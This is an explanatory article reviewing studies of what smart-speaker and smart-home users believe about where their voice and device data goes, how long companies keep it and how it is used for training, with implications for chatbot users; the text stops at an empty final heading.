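# Where users think their data goes: what smart-home studies imply about beliefs on chatbot retention and training

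## What is a mental model of data flow, and how do researchers find out what people picture?

Smart speakers and chatbots both take a request in ordinary language, send it to a company's computers and return a result. Privacy researchers study what users think happens in between. For example, someone might ask a smart speaker to turn off the bedroom light, then describe a rash on her arm to a chatbot built on a large language model. She has probably never looked up where each request went or how long a copy will stay there, but if an interviewer asked her, she would very likely have an answer.

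The request about the light can involve more than the speaker and the lamp. The speaker typically sends a recording of her voice to the cloud, meaning computers that a company runs and customers reach over the internet. A vendor is the company that sells and runs a smart device or the service behind it, and the lamp and the speaker may well have different vendors. The speaker and its vendor's servers together act as a hub, the device or service through which she controls the other devices in her home. The data flow is the whole route, including each place where somebody stores or reuses the data.

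Her message about the rash goes to the chatbot's provider, the company that runs it. She could easily be right about one part of what happens next and wrong about another. The provider may keep a conversation log, a stored record of what she and the chatbot wrote. Retention is how long the company keeps data, including copies that no longer appear on her screen. Training use, which is separate from retention, means the company uses her text to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. If training use is on by default and she can switch it off, the switch is an opt-out. A chatbot may also have a memory feature, which saves facts or past chats and supplies them in later conversations without changing the model. Employees or contractors may read some conversations, which is called human review. If the provider has already trained a model on her chat,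 deleting the log doesn't change that model. Removing the influence of particular data from a trained model takes a different procedure, called unlearning.

### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what the system will do. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman describes watching people do arithmetic on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud, then questioning them about the machines. They were reasonably experienced users, but all of them had doubts about exactly what the clear keys erased. They pressed CLEAR several times before a new problem, whether or not the machine needed it. In the middle of a problem they were reluctant to press it, in case it erased too much. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she was afraid of wiping the calculator's memory by accident. People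 can have the same doubt about what a delete button deletes.

Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that a model need not be accurate as long as it works. By that standard, calculator users who pressed CLEAR more often than necessary had a sensible habit, because it worked on every calculator and saved them from remembering how each one differed. Mistakes about data flow are harder to notice, because a wrong model can work for years. A smart light turns off whether or not its owner knows that a distant server was involved. Someone who misunderstands a retention period gets no sign of the mistake, such as the wrong sum that a calculator user would eventually get.

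Norman's chapter also has notation that helps in reading this kind of research. The system is *t*, and C(*t*) is an accurate description of it, such as an engineer or teacher would give. M(*t*) is the user's own model of the system, and C(M(*t*)) is a scientist's model of that model. Researchers can't compare M(*t*) with *t* directly. They compare C(M(*t*)), their interpretation of a user's drawing or answer, with C(*t*), which they base on what they could find out about the company. Either can be wrong.

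### Drawing, thinking aloud and interviews

Researchers studying data flow often start by asking participants to draw everything that happens during an action, such as switching off the light by voice, including the devices, the companies and the arrows between them. Participants think aloud as they draw. The researchers usually also hold a semi-structured interview, in which they have a list of topics but can follow up anything unexpected. Drawing an arrow pushes participants to decide where the data ends up, whereas in speech they can easily say that a recording "goes to the cloud" without deciding whose cloud.

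Drawing also helps participants remember. In *Revealing Cumulative Risks in Online Personal Information* (2022), participants sketched throughout interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and added to their sketches as they remembered more. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) says drawing brings out ideas that structured interviews often miss, but it also cites the argument that sketching helps people form ideas as well as record them. That is useful to a designer, but it is a source of error for a researcher who wants to know what someone believed before the interview.

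Small samples are the other limit. For *Understanding user perceptions of privacy, and configuration challenges in home automation* (2017), Kaaz, Hoffer and colleagues had seven people draw how data moved between an app and a smart device. One participant's drawing changed after she set up the device. Studying seven people can reveal that a belief exists and what it looks like in detail, but not how common it is. Even with a random sample, if two people in seven make the same mistake, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to about 70%. This sample wasn't random, since Kaaz and colleagues deliberately recruited older people from non-technical backgrounds.

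*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to measuring how well people understand AI systems, lists further trade-offs. Interviews depend heavily on how well the interviewer frames questions. Think-aloud sessions yield rich material that takes a long time to transcribe and analyse. People also overestimate how well they understand complex systems, although having to explain a system out loud can correct this. The guide recommends using more than one method because the results do not always agree. In an earlier experiment it cites, a good diagram was not associated with better predictions of what the system would do.

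Prediction tasks are therefore a useful supplement. For the chatbot, a researcher might ask, "You delete this conversation today. Could anyone at the company read it next week?" The question is quick, and it tests prediction, which is what a mental model is for. The guide advises asking for a confidence rating and an explanation with each prediction.

To compare drawings, researchers have to turn them into something they can count. One technique in the guide breaks an expert's account into concepts, relations and propositions, then calculates what percentage of them also appear in the participant's account. For example, if an expert's version of the light request contains the speaker, the speaker's vendor, the lamp's vendor and the lamp, someone who draws only a speaker connected to a lamp has two of the four concepts. The score measures only completeness, so it doesn't reflect how much an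 omitted server might matter to that person's privacy.

### Survey questions, and the answers they create

Finding out how common a belief is takes many more people, so researchers usually use a questionnaire. Surveys on chatbot settings, for instance, can ask hundreds of users whether a provider keeps deleted conversations. Fixed answers are easy to count but hard to interpret, a problem political scientists have studied closely in surveys of political knowledge. *Measurement Gap* describes some respondents who mark an answer without knowing it and others who know the answer but do not mark it.

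Guessing can make many more respondents seem to know an answer than actually do. Suppose 55% choose the right answer to a question with four options, and everyone who does not know guesses at random. The 45% who are wrong split evenly over three options, 15% each, so another 15% must have chosen the right option by luck, and only 40% knew. Many natural questions about chatbots are yes-or-no questions, for which the correction is much larger. If 70% answer one correctly, the 30% who are wrong imply another 30% who guessed right, which again leaves 40%. For political knowledge items, *Measurement Gap* cites an earlier estimate that 22% of correct answers are guesses, which also assumes that every wrong answer is a random guess.

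*Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* found that the number and difficulty of a survey question's answer options affect results so much that researchers who ask the same question with different options may disagree about how much the public knows.

A survey question can also create the belief it is meant to measure. Luskin and Sood (2018), in *The Waters of Casablanca*, give the example of a respondent who knows only that Massachusetts votes heavily Democratic and has to name the party of one of its senators. The respondent infers "Democrat" on the spot, so the answer may be right even though the respondent did not hold that belief before the question. Someone who knows that companies like to keep data can likewise infer, when asked, that a chatbot provider keeps logs. The effect can also outlast the survey. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs* reports that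 people who have answered a knowledge question tend to know more about the subject in later rounds.

One remedy is to ask openly before naming anything. Windl, Schlegel and Mayer did this in *Exploring Users’ Mental Models and Privacy Concerns During Interconnected Interactions*, a 2024 survey of 120 people. Each participant read about a situation, such as streaming music from a phone to a smart speaker, and wrote in their own words what the risks were and who was responsible for protecting their data. In a second round, the survey named the parties and participants rated each one. In the written answers about linked devices, participants mentioned the smartphone company 16 times and the app provider 65 times. When the survey named the smartphone brand, they rated their concern about it lower than for the other parties, but still high. The comparison is loose because responsibility and concern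 are different questions, but some of that concern probably arose only after participants saw the list. Overall concern also rose between the rounds, but the design cannot separate the effect of reflecting on the situation from the effect of learning who was involved.

Researchers have to grade open answers, and the grading can affect the results. Windl and colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 5, where a 5 meant naming at least two parties and fully understanding the risks. About 12% scored a 5. Participants with higher scores also mentioned more distinct details, which Windl and colleagues took as a sign that better understanding produces fuller answers. Some of that correlation may come from the grading, because a person who knew a lot but wrote little would have scored low.

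### What counts as the right answer

Calling a belief wrong requires a reliable account of the system, C(*t*), and for a company's handling of data this account is often the weakest part of a study. One source is the privacy policy, but it describes what the company allows itself to do, often in broad terms. A company that says it "may share" data with partners may not be doing so. Luskin and Sood would restrict "misinformation" to claims that are plainly false, which suggests not scoring many beliefs about such practices as right or wrong.

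The other source is network traffic. A researcher records what passes between a device and the internet, and can see which servers the device contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Encryption usually hides the content. The recording also doesn't cover what happens inside the company's own computers, so it cannot show retention, human review or training use. In the light example, traffic could show whether her speaker contacted anyone besides its vendor. In the rash example, nearly everything she might care about happens after the message arrives, so an outside researcher has little to go on except what the company tells users about its data practices. Studies that combine the two kinds of evidence are uncommon. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) found that researchers seldom analyse datasets alongside their user studies.

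### False, missing and unsure beliefs

Suppose a provider keeps deleted conversations for thirty days. One user is sure that deletion is immediate, which is a false belief. Another has never thought about it and so has no belief. A third correctly thinks that a copy probably stays for a while, but is not confident. On a yes-or-no question, the first user would answer incorrectly, the third would answer correctly, and the second would guess nearly at random.

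Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000), in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, distinguished the misinformed, who firmly hold a wrong belief, from the uninformed, who hold none. In a telephone survey in Illinois, they gave one group of respondents a multiple-choice quiz on welfare and asked after each item how confident they were. Excluding people who said they did not know, between two-thirds and 90% of the answers to each item were wrong. The distinction matters because Kuklinski and colleagues expected misinformed people to resist correct facts in a way that uninformed people would not. Luskin and Sood add a category, mere belief, for weakly held beliefs, right or wrong. Norman had already noticed weakly held correct beliefs among the calculator users, some of whom doubted knowledge that was complete. One of them explained pressing CLEAR repeatedly by saying that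 there were several registers, or internal stores, to empty. This was true of the four-function calculator, which did need two presses.

Asking people how confident they are does not settle whether they hold a firm belief, however. Across five surveys, Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions*, asked the same people the same factual questions twice. Those who had claimed complete certainty about a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those equally certain of a wrong answer gave it about 0.75. This pattern held even for falsehoods that nobody has a stake in, such as electrons being larger than atoms. Graham interprets most confident wrong answers as "miseducated" guesses, which people infer from something else they half know. A "don't know" option filters out blind guesses but does not isolate the firm believers.

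Graham did not ask about privacy, and beliefs about companies may be more stable than beliefs about electrons. Still, much of what people say about their data looks like this kind of inference. For example, someone who has seen files vanish from a laptop folder may infer that a chat that vanishes from the sidebar is gone too. If a survey finds that 40% of users believe chats are deleted immediately, far fewer may be willing to defend that belief, and a short notice might be enough to change the minds of the rest.

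### Knowing more and doing more

In the best-known study of how people picture the internet, *My Data Just Goes Everywhere*, Kang, Dabbish and colleagues (2015) asked people with and without a background in computing to draw how it works. Lay people drew simpler pictures, which left out the internet's layers and many of the organisations and other parties involved. Most of these gaps are missing beliefs, and someone who doesn't know an intermediary exists has no reason to wonder what it keeps. People with more detailed technical models saw more threats to their privacy, possibly because they knew more accurately where in the network particular risks could arise.

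However, Kang and colleagues found no direct relationship between people's technical background and the steps they took to control their privacy or improve their security. A qualitative study can easily miss a modest link, so one may still exist. Any link might be weak because protective steps can take effort or because the product may not offer them. Someone who knows which servers handle a voice command still has to use them if the light will not respond otherwise. Kang and colleagues concluded that policies and systems should protect people without relying too much on what users do for themselves.

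## Where does the data go when a smart device is used?

Amazon describes in some detail how Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers, handles a spoken request, partly because other vendors need instructions for connecting their products. Other assistants may work differently. Suppose the woman with the bedroom light has an Echo speaker and a lamp from another vendor, and says, "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light."

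### One command, step by step

An Amazon Echo speaker's microphones are on before the user speaks. The speaker compares the sounds in the room with the acoustic pattern of a wake word, usually "Alexa". By default, it doesn't store or send audio until it detects that pattern or someone presses a button, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. A ring on the speaker then turns blue, and the speaker starts streaming audio to Amazon's cloud, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word.

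Amazon's servers use more computing power to check for the wake word again, and they end the stream if they don't find it. *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* gives the name "Alex" and a voice on television as examples of sounds that can trigger a speaker by mistake. Audio from these accidental activations can appear in the customer's voice history, so the first stored copy may be of something the customer never meant to send.

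Speech recognition software on the servers then turns the audio into text, so Amazon has both a recording and a transcript. From the text, Alexa identifies which device she means and what she wants done, and generates a short structured message that Amazon calls a directive. In the kitchen light example from Amazon's developer guide, the directive specifies the operation and the lamp, and includes information that authenticates the customer.

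Alexa sends the directive to an add-on, a small program written by the lamp's vendor or another developer that runs on Amazon's cloud computing service. The add-on passes the instruction to the vendor's servers, which signal the lamp. This works because she linked her account with the lamp's vendor to her Amazon account during setup. The vendor can tell that this customer's lamp went off at this moment, but it doesn't receive her voice.

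The add-on then reports to Alexa whether the operation worked, so that Alexa can answer her. In developer documentation from September 2026, Amazon asks for the lamp's full state in this reply, including its brightness, colour and connection. It also expects a separate report within three seconds of any change, including changes somebody makes by hand. Amazon may keep this history, so it can have a record of when the bedroom lamp goes off each night even if nobody speaks to the speaker. People who think of data collection as recording speech can easily miss this.

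The command can leave at least four copies:

| Copy | Who holds it | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of her voice | Amazon | Until she deletes it, or for 3 or 18 months if she chooses that. If she chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes it after processing the request |
| Transcript | Amazon | The same, except that if she doesn't save recordings it stays for 30 days after her last request in that chat |
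| The lamp's status and usage history | Amazon | Until she deletes it, or for 3 or 18 months if she chooses that |
| The lamp vendor's own record | The lamp's vendor | The vendor decides |

Deleting one of these doesn't delete the others, so if she clears her voice recordings, the lamp's history stays. If she sets the lamp's history to delete automatically, Amazon may still keep a summary, such as that a particular light is often on in the evening. While Amazon processes a deletion request, it may go on using the data to personalise her experience. It may also keep copies that it no longer links to her account, and it may keep using systems that it trained on her data after it has deleted the data itself.

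### When the lamp is under local control

Some lamps do not need their vendor's servers. Matter, a standard from an industry body, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, lets a controller such as a smart speaker operate devices from different vendors over the home's own network. Amazon tells developers that Alexa can control a Matter lamp without a separate hub or an add-on. This shortens the route from the speaker to the lamp, but the user's voice still goes to Amazon's cloud for speech recognition.

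Vendors can keep their own cloud connection alongside Matter, for example so that customers can control a lamp while they are away. In its *Matter FAQ*, the Connectivity Standards Alliance says that fully protecting privacy depends on the device makers and service providers as well as on the standard. A buyer therefore can't tell from the Matter logo on the box whether the lamp also sends data to its vendor.

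Some Echo speakers can handle simple requests, such as turning off a light, without an internet connection, but they upload the recording once the connection returns. A user whose speaker turned off a lamp while offline could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the recording would stay in the house.

The variety also makes research harder. A participant's drawing that omits the lamp's vendor is incomplete if the lamp depends on the vendor's cloud, but may be correct for a Matter lamp. A study that compares every drawing with one standard diagram could mark accurate drawings of participants' own homes as wrong.

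### What the traffic shows

Amazon's documentation describes the route Amazon designed, but network traffic can show whether devices contact anyone else. In the largest early effort to study this traffic, *IoT Inspector* (Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2019), volunteers ran a free program on a home computer. The program made the computer pose as the home's router, so that traffic from the devices passed through it. It did not collect the traffic's content, to protect the volunteers' privacy.

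Within months, 4,322 people had contributed traffic from 44,956 devices. Huang and colleagues analysed the 8,131 devices that owners had labelled by type and vendor in the first 26 days. Of 984 televisions and streaming sticks, 404 (41%) contacted servers on a published list of advertisers and trackers. They contacted about 350 of the listed domains in all. The true share could well be higher, because half of the volunteers who sent traffic collected less than about 35 minutes of it. The volunteers were also interested enough in their devices to install a monitoring tool, so their homes may not be typical.

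Huang and colleagues also found that some vendors don't run their own servers for controlling devices and instead use a platform company, such as TuYa in China or PubNub in California. Four of the 12 smart plug vendors in the data used TuYa. A platform company can see when a device switches on and off, which can indicate when people are asleep or out. The researchers had no evidence that the platforms kept or analysed this information. But if the lamp's vendor uses a platform, three companies are on the data's route, and the platform's name may not appear on the lamp or in the Alexa app.

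Traffic alone reveals less about Alexa, because nearly everything goes to Amazon first. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, therefore looked for traces of the data in advertising. They set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an invented interest, such as fashion, dating or the smart home. They installed the 50 most-reviewed skills (Alexa's equivalent of apps, such as the lamp's add-on) in the matching category on each speaker. A computer then spoke the skills' sample commands aloud. A tenth speaker, the control, had no skills.

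All 446 skills that loaded contacted Amazon, and 31 also contacted third parties, including podcast advertising and tracking companies. Iqbal and colleagues then visited popular websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show it an advert. Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids, but after the speakers had used the skills, six of the nine accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control.

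The smart-home account was not one of the six. Its median bid was more than double the control's, 0.071 against 0.030 per thousand views, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons. The study's most quoted figure, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average, and that account's bids as a whole were not significantly higher either. Each interest had only one account, so a quirk of one account could look like an effect of its interest, although this is less likely because the accounts showed no clear difference before the skills were used.

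The best evidence about smart-home use came from the data that Iqbal and colleagues asked Amazon for on each account. For the smart-home account, the file listed advertising interests in electronics, DIY and tools, and home and kitchen products. At the time, Amazon's policies did not clearly state that it used Alexa interactions to infer such interests. Of the 188 skill policies the researchers could examine, 129 didn't mention Alexa or Amazon.

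Amazon now tells customers that some adverts on Alexa may reflect what they ask for, and offers a setting to turn this off. The setting doesn't cover adverts in Amazon's other services, such as Fire TV, even when people use Alexa to control them.

### Reviewers, training and the 2023 case

Most of what the public knows about how Amazon has handled recordings on its own computers comes from journalists, a senator and a regulator. In a June 2019 letter, an Amazon vice president told Senator Chris Coons that the company kept recordings and transcripts until customers deleted them, according to Android Authority's *Amazon basically keeps your Alexa recordings for as long as it wants* (2019).

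Earlier that year, news reports revealed that Amazon workers were listening to Alexa recordings. *Everything you say to Alexa now becomes training material for AI*, published by the ad-blocking company AdGuard, puts the number of workers with access in the thousands. An Amazon spokesman said that staff annotated only an extremely small sample, and that this helped the company "train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems". Amazon still describes the process in much the same way. For example, if a customer asks for the weather in Austin and Alexa hears "Boston", a reviewer might correct the error so that the software can learn from it.

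The "extremely small" sample includes only the recordings that people listen to. Amazon says that training relies only in part on human review, and it doesn't say how many recordings it uses without a human listener. A user can therefore use the sample size to judge her chance of being overheard, but not the chance that her recordings are used for training.

Apple and Google suspended similar programmes in 2019, after an Apple contractor revealed that reviewers often heard private conversations. Amazon kept its programme and added an opt-out, which iClarified described at the time. To opt out, customers had to find a single switch in the Alexa app's privacy settings that covered both human review and the use of recordings to develop new features.

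In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over its recordings of children, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. A federal law limits how long companies may keep data about children under 13 and gives parents the right to have it deleted. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default and did not remove the transcripts from all its databases when parents asked for deletion. The FTC said the recordings were valuable because children speak differently from adults, so a large store of their speech would help Amazon train Alexa to understand them.

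Amazon denied breaking the law and settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. It paid $25 million, and the order barred it from building or improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete. Amazon afterwards overhauled Alexa's privacy settings, according to AIhub's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon* (2025). The company now removes children's profiles after 18 months without use, unless a parent opts out. It still says it trains its models on children's requests.

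Amazon acknowledged in 2019 that it used household speech for training, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A parent in 2023 could also have pressed delete and seen the entry disappear while, if the FTC was right, a text copy remained. Chatbot users may have the same experience now.

### Alexa+ and the end of on-device processing

Until 2025, some Echo owners could use a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process most audio itself instead of sending it to Amazon. According to BGR, the setting was available on only three Echo models, and only to customers in the United States who used English. Exceptions included calls, messages and the recordings that teach Alexa to recognise a particular voice.

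Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025. In an email to customers who used it, the company said it was adding generative AI features that depend on the processing power of its cloud. Amazon moved customers who did nothing to the "Don't save recordings" setting (Gülen, 2025, *Amazon just killed a vital Alexa privacy feature*).

The two names sound alike, but under the new setting the audio leaves the house. Amazon deletes it after processing, keeps the transcript for the 30 days shown in the table, and switches off features that rely on recognising the customer's voice. This is a large change for someone worried about the sound of her home reaching a company, but a small one for someone worried mainly about a permanent archive of recordings.

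The generative AI features belong to Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on large language models. The light command changes little, since Alexa still sends a directive to the add-on, which still calls the lamp vendor's servers. The bigger change is that joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue without repeating the wake word. Amazon warns that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for another request. The blue light still shows when the speaker is sending audio, but she has to be looking at it to notice.

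Alexa+ also carries information from one conversation to another, much as a chatbot's memory feature does. If a user says she likes Thai food, later restaurant suggestions may reflect it. Some of this information can reach other companies. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa may pass on what she said earlier about snorkelling gear and beaches, so the music company may learn where she is thinking of going.

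Customers can also give Alexa+ documents, images and emails. If a customer sends it a doctor's letter about a rash and later deletes the letter, Amazon may keep the text it extracted, a summary, and any calendar entry it made from the letter.

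## What do smart-home users believe about where their data goes?

Tabassum, Kosinski and Lipford (2019, *I don't own the data*) interviewed 23 people who lived with smart devices and asked them to draw where their data went. Their paper gives the most detailed account of where owners think their data goes. Tabassum's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding End-Users' Privacy Perceptions, Concerns, Behaviors, and Needs in the Smart Home* (2022), describes the same interviews at greater length.

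All 23 participants had at least three connected devices, and 20 had a voice assistant. Earlier studies had mostly recruited enthusiasts, so the researchers also looked for people who lived with devices that someone else had installed. Nine participants had taken no part in the installation. In remote interviews lasting about an hour, participants assembled their drawings from ready-made shapes and lines on a shared page while explaining them aloud. The researchers then sorted the drawings by how much of the system they covered.

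### Two ways of picturing a smart home

Nine participants had what the researchers called an advanced model, which included the router, the hub, and data going to a company's servers and back. One explained that his Echo waited for a trigger word, then opened a connection to Amazon, which worked out the command and passed it to the system that ran his devices. All nine had installed their devices themselves.

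Twelve participants had a service-oriented model. They drew the devices they used and whatever they controlled them with, but not the equipment in between. For the bedroom light, such a drawing would show a speaker, a lamp and perhaps the Wi-Fi. A few mentioned the cloud while drawing. The researchers did not classify the other two because one recording was distorted and one participant's spouse had helped with the drawing.

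Yet when the interviewer asked where the data was stored, all 23 said at least some of it was outside the home. Twenty named the cloud or a vendor's server, and three had only a vague idea, such as "some kind of database". Someone who leaves a server out of a drawing may therefore still know it exists. But the question could have led some people to work out the answer on the spot, so the number who had thought about storage before the interview is probably between the few who drew it and all 23.

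Zeng, Mare and Roesner found a similar range in *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes*. They interviewed 15 people in February 2017 and sorted their mental models into three levels. At the simplest level, one participant drew a line from each device to its phone app. Another drew the layout of his house with the devices in place, but no connection between his lights and his Echo.

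Users are especially likely to overlook companies other than the speaker's vendor. For *More than Smart Speakers* (2019), Abdi, Ramokapane and Such interviewed 17 owners of Amazon and Google speakers in January and February 2019 about built-in functions, other companies' skills, control of other smart devices, and shopping. Participants often thought only of their own household and the speaker's vendor, even when they were using another company's skill or lamp. Only six of the 17 used the speaker to manage other devices, so the evidence on lamps is thin. For a lamp that uses the Matter standard, this belief could now be correct.

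People judged what a device collected mostly by what it visibly did. In the 2019 interviews, everyone with a smart camera or doorbell knew that it recorded video, but none of them showed awareness that the phone app tracked their location. Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy*, found the same pattern in interviews with 11 people in eight US households between November 2016 and February 2017. Several doubted that anything without a camera or microphone was a privacy risk. "There's nothing that a thermostat knows except what temperature our house is," one said. They overlooked what data from such devices can reveal about a household's routine.

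Tabassum and colleagues' participants were more aware of this. Fourteen said companies could infer habits and preferences from device data, and 11 mentioned their daily schedule. One pointed out that her lights could show when she was asleep. Public awareness may have grown in the about two years between the studies. Another likely reason is that Tabassum and colleagues asked directly what companies could infer, which may have prompted some answers.

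### Judging by the company

Ten of the 23 participants based their explanations of data practices partly on their opinion of a particular company, often formed by using its other products. Only two said they had learned anything from a privacy policy.

Most participants did not know how long vendors kept their data, except for video. Five reasoned that Google and Amazon would keep data forever, or for a very long time, because they had the resources, and that smaller companies would not. Six thought that large companies kept customers' data to themselves and only small ones shared it. One participant suspected that Amazon had bought Ring, the doorbell company, to get its data. Another thought companies would not sell data because doing so would upset their customers.

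A company's size is a poor guide to whether it keeps data or shares it. A small vendor can rent storage cheaply, and a large one may choose to delete. People who trust a large company to keep data to itself also overlook the other developers who run skills on its assistant and receive the requests meant for those skills. But people had to rely on something, and often a company's reputation was all they knew about it.

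Zheng and colleagues found that reputation also affected what people bought. Their participants checked reviews and brands before choosing a device, then generally assumed that a well-known company would protect their data, though they had no way to check. They trusted Amazon and Google to have good security, and they also trusted Philips and Belkin, which were household names but had limited experience with connected products. Ten of the 11 did not mind device vendors collecting their data, but all 11 would have objected to their internet provider doing so. Some companies, such as Comcast, were both internet providers and vendors of smart-home products.

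In the summer of 2017, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker owners and 17 people who had decided against buying one (*Alexa, Are You Listening?*, 2018). Many in both groups reasoned that a company would not record continuously because the recordings would take too much storage and too much computing power to search. One person called the amount of data "astronomical".

A year of continuous audio takes up about 63 gigabytes when compressed to 16 kilobits per second, a rate that keeps speech intelligible, and fits on an inexpensive memory card. The speaker owners were largely right that their devices did not record everything, but this was because vendors designed them to wait for a wake word, and accidental activations still happen. Anyone who expects storage costs to stop companies from keeping everything will be wrong about a company that wants to do so.

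### Who set the device up

Video was the exception in Tabassum and colleagues' interviews. All seven people who had installed their own camera or video doorbell knew either that they could delete the video or how many days the vendor kept it. The three whose camera someone else had installed were unsure of both. The researchers suggest that installers learned the rules because many vendors sell cloud storage of video as a separate subscription. Buyers have to check how long recordings last to decide whether to pay for it, whereas a smart light requires no decision about storage.

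The installers also had less of an advantage with voice assistants. Of the 20 participants who had one, 15 knew about the log where they could review what they had said to it. The other five had taken no part in the installation. Some of the 15 did not know they could delete entries, and four suspected in 2019 that Amazon or Google might keep the data after they had deleted it. The US government made a similar allegation in its 2023 case against Amazon.

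People sometimes worried more than they needed to because they did not know how their devices worked. One woman removed the indoor camera from her apartment, not knowing that she could have used it only for live viewing or deleted the recordings. She told the interviewer that she would have deleted them if there had been an easy way. Another woman thought a yellow light on her Echo meant that the speaker was listening to her conversation, when it meant that a package had arrived. Her husband explained the light, but she still wanted the speaker out of the house.

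Lau and colleagues also found that people who did not manage a speaker knew less about it. Three of their 17 owners did not know about the button that mutes the microphones, and two of those three were secondary users, who shared a speaker someone else managed. A household of four may have only one person who sees the setup screens, so a vendor that explains its data practices only during setup may never reach the other three.

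### What a better picture changed

Tabassum and colleagues found that the nine participants with the advanced model were about as concerned and as careful as the others, which suggests that ignorance of the data flow wasn't the main reason people did little to protect themselves. Both groups had similar beliefs about how companies used and shared data, and similar worries, most of which came from ordinary computing. Seventeen of the 23 participants mentioned a breach of the company's servers, and 11 mentioned someone hacking their devices or Wi-Fi. People with the advanced model listed more examples of threats, but few participants in either group were seriously worried.

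The one clear difference was in the technical tools people mentioned. All nine people with the advanced model mentioned tools such as firewalls, separate local servers or a VPN, compared with only three of the others. A VPN encrypts a household's traffic and routes it through another company. Five of these 12 people were not using the tools they mentioned. Participants with the service-oriented model mostly changed their passwords or behaved differently around the devices. For example, one woman kept close to the wall on her way to the kitchen so that the camera would not catch her in her robe.

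Part of the explanation is that the tools take work to use. Three people with the advanced model said effective protection was too much trouble, and one of them said he would have to buy equipment and run the services himself. Others gave reasons unrelated to technical knowledge. Fifteen accepted losing some data in exchange for convenience, and nine thought they were unlikely targets. Nine said companies already knew so much about them that a smart device made no difference.

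A more basic explanation is that the advanced model described the network. Someone can know which wireless protocol connects the lamp to the hub, and correctly draw the arrow to Amazon's servers, without knowing how long Amazon keeps the recording or who may listen to it. Most of the practices that might worry an owner happen after the data reaches the vendor's server, where the drawing ends. The researchers suggest much the same, attributing both groups' similar beliefs to a general lack of exposure to companies' data policies.

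The study is too small to rule out a real difference between the two groups. Even if seven of the nine people with the advanced model (78%) had some worry, compared with only four of the 12 with the service-oriented model (33%), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve. Tabassum and colleagues say that their counts are not meant as quantitative results.

Zeng and colleagues found that technical knowledge affected which dangers people thought of. Only participants with a more accurate technical model mentioned devices that send data without encryption, while those with a simpler model worried about weak passwords and unsecured Wi-Fi. But technical knowledge hardly affected how concerned they were about the companies. Eight of the 15 participants mentioned that a company might collect or misuse their data but said this did not concern them, and only one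 was concerned. No more than five people reported the same protective step, and only two mentioned deleting camera recordings or other logs.

The two studies disagree somewhat about whether knowledge changes the threats people see, but neither found that it led people to do much to protect themselves. Kang and colleagues reported the same about the internet in 2015.

Knowing about a privacy control rarely led owners to use it for privacy, either. In Lau and colleagues' study, 15 of the 17 owners knew that they could review their recordings, but only one had ever deleted any. Most looked at the log out of curiosity or for amusement, and only two saw it as a way to protect their privacy. Three found it reassuring because it showed only their commands. Eleven knew about the mute button, but just two had used it, one of them mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Several pointed out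 that walking over to press a button defeats the purpose of a hands-free device.

### How long do the recordings last?

Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers in February 2019. Participants installed a browser extension that fetched the list of their stored requests, picked five at random and played them back during the survey. They were therefore judging specific recordings, which might be their own request for a song or their child's, rather than voice data in the abstract. The researchers never had access to the recordings.

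Malkin and colleagues asked what happened to the audio after the assistant had answered:

| Belief about the recording | Share of owners |
|---|---|
| The company keeps it indefinitely (correct at the time) | 48.3% |
| The company saves it temporarily | 41.4% |
| The company does not save it | 4.3% |
| Unsure | 6.0% |

The 116 participants were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error on the first figure would be about nine points either way. Malkin and colleagues recruited them from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and all of them were willing to install an unfamiliar extension. They also controlled the speaker, so others in their households probably knew less.

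Among the wrong answers, nearly ten times as many people chose "temporarily" as "not at all". If everyone who didn't know had guessed at random, the two numbers would have been similar. People who chose "temporarily" may have reasoned that the company needs the audio to answer the user's question and has no use for it afterwards. This is a sensible inference, and it would be correct if the company had no other reason to keep recordings.

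Of the 116 owners, 51 knew of a page where they could see and hear their past requests, and 28 of those knew they could delete recordings there. Nine had ever done so, and only one did it regularly. Those who knew how to delete recordings but had never done so said they had nothing they needed to remove.

Owners could also be wrong about who else in their household had access to the recordings. About 72% believed that nobody else did, but many of them also reported that another member had the Alexa or Google app, which can be enough to open the whole history. Malkin and colleagues estimate that up to 27.6% of owners may have been confused about this.

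A survey today could not score the answers the same way. Shortly after the fieldwork, Google let users turn on automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, and news reports suggested that it had also stopped saving recordings by default. Amazon has since added similar settings but still stores recordings indefinitely by default. An owner who says recordings are stored "temporarily" may now be right, depending on the company and on a setting that someone else in the house may have chosen.

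### Expecting too much storage

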